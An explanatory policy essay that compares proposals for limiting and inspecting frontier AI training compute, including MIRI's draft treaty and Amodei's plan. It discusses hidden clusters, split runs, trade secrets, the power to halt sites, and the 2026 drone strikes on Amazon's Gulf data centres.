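Approval has to come before training starts because large data centres can perform the necessary computation so quickly. If each H100 has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, 16 of them would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴, while Colossus 2 could reach 10²⁴ in 28 minutes.

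| | Employees' letter | Amodei's plan | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None proposed | New frontier models, when training or internal use begins | Approval above 10²² FLOP, a ban above 10²⁴, and monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Inspector | None proposed | Agencies, licensed testers and evaluators inside companies | An international body, with American and Chinese inspectors |
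| Evidence | None proposed | Risk assessments, tests, incidents and safety practices | Chips, code, data, operations and the model during training |
| Response to danger or a breach | Tools for slowing development | The government blocks release, training or internal use | A pause, loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attack |

MIRI accepts that governments won't sign such a treaty now and suggests smaller steps, beginning with domestic chip tracking and better communication between American and Chinese officials. Some of this has started. In his essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

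### Split runs, hidden sites and cheaper training

A developer could avoid a limit on large buildings by dividing a training run among several smaller ones. This slows training, but the largest runs may have to be split anyway. In late 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than any single site has today. The treaty counts a split run's operations wherever they take place, and it also restricts research into distributed training. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators could ask a company about all its sites at once.

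Small hidden sites are a bigger problem. Epoch mainly looks for sites that will reach about 100 MW. With chips like those in Colossus 2, that much power can run about 116,000 H100-equivalents, over 7,000 times the treaty's limit. A cluster just above the limit would use about 14 kilowatts, as much as five electric kettles, and satellites could not detect it.

Scher and colleagues therefore rely on other evidence. Intelligence agencies and police would trace chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Tracking only new chips would not be enough, because chips already in use could still train a dangerous model. Governments could probably find most large clusters this way, but finding nearly all the small ones would be much harder. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Its owner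 could not compete with today's leading developers, but might not need to if they had all stopped training.

Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. To give the same protection, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to check home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable.

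Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. This is the treaty's most troubling provision because it restricts what scientists may study, and it is hard to verify because people can work out ideas without many chips. But Scher and colleagues are right that without it, the limits on chips would soon lose much of their effect.

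The problem is less serious for a slowdown of a few months, because leading companies will still want the largest sites available, and inspectors can find those. Site inspections are therefore better suited to delaying the leading developers than to keeping everyone below a fixed level for decades.

### Trade secrets and political power

Inspectors would see valuable secrets, sometimes from several companies in one building. Anthropic and SpaceXAI, for example, are competitors that both use Colossus 2. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would read code and data in person at a secure site, with supervision and a log of what they looked at. Inspectors from China and the United States could still learn a good deal about how the other country trains its models. Scher and colleagues accept this risk. They hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually reduce the need for inspections,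 but for now inspectors would need regular physical access.

Control over the sites also brings political power. Sastry and colleagues list centralisation of power among the main risks of governing compute. The treaty would initially give the United States and China a joint veto over changes, so other members would have to follow rules they could not block. Scher and colleagues argue that without an agreement, control of superintelligence could fall to between one and ten people. That argument is strong only for those who expect superintelligence soon, since countries would have to give up control of their chips now.

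The treaty also leaves the chips where a government could seize them. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and cooperate in removing its ability to build superintelligence, but it could break that promise and restart training at once. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter plan that would decommission the chips and the factories that make them, so that rebuilding might take a decade or more. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

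Amodei's plan would give similar power to one government, which could use it to favour some companies or punish others. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this a realistic concern. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. To work, that process would need published criteria and a quick appeal to someone outside the agency that gave the order.

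### What it takes to stop a site

A developer can stop a training run without closing the data centre, save the partly trained weights and resume later. An inspector would then have to confirm that the chips were idle or doing permitted work, and that nobody had copied the weights to another site to continue training there. If the developer refused to stop, the site's owner could disconnect the machines.

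Cutting the power is the crudest option, but it can be complicated. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee, but it has its own batteries and gets electricity from gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi, so shutting off its supply could require action in two states. Many other large sites have backup generators.

Probably no current US law gives the government a general power to stop domestic training. The June 2026 order against Anthropic relied on export controls, which concern transfers to foreigners. A new law would have to specify which officials may enter a site, what danger justifies an order and how a company can challenge it. Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days, so a hearing might come too late unless officials could first impose a short emergency pause.

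Shutting down a whole data centre to stop one training job might also interrupt hosted models that people are using, depending on what else the site runs. Epoch estimates that the servers and networks at a one-gigawatt site cost $26 billion, so each idle day would cost about $14 million if they lose their value evenly over five years. An inspector who can identify and stop a single job causes much less harm than one who can only shut down the site.

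Under the draft treaty, a government suspected of a breach would have five days to answer questions. The coalition could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or impose sanctions. Military force would be lawful only in an emergency or after other methods had failed, and would have to end once the banned work stopped.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon had confirmed the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that Iran had confirmed targeting the company's cloud. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called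 the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate data centres that back one another up. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that the usual backups failed because the attack damaged several sites at once. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that this disrupted banking, payments, food delivery and ride services. Later in March, Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026) reported another interruption. At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs to take several months and advised customers to move to other regions (Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take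 months*).

A treaty that gathered chips into fewer sites would make each site a more valuable target. Keeping the locations secret would offer little protection, since any government with good satellite images can find buildings of this size. Air defences would help more, as would spreading the chips across distant sites, though that would give inspectors more places to visit.

The strikes also show that using force to stop a training run at a shared site would probably disrupt services for many people who have nothing to do with AI development. Governments could reduce that harm by separating large training clusters from ordinary cloud services. Even a successful attack might only delay the training, because a developer with a copy of the weights elsewhere could continue on other chips.
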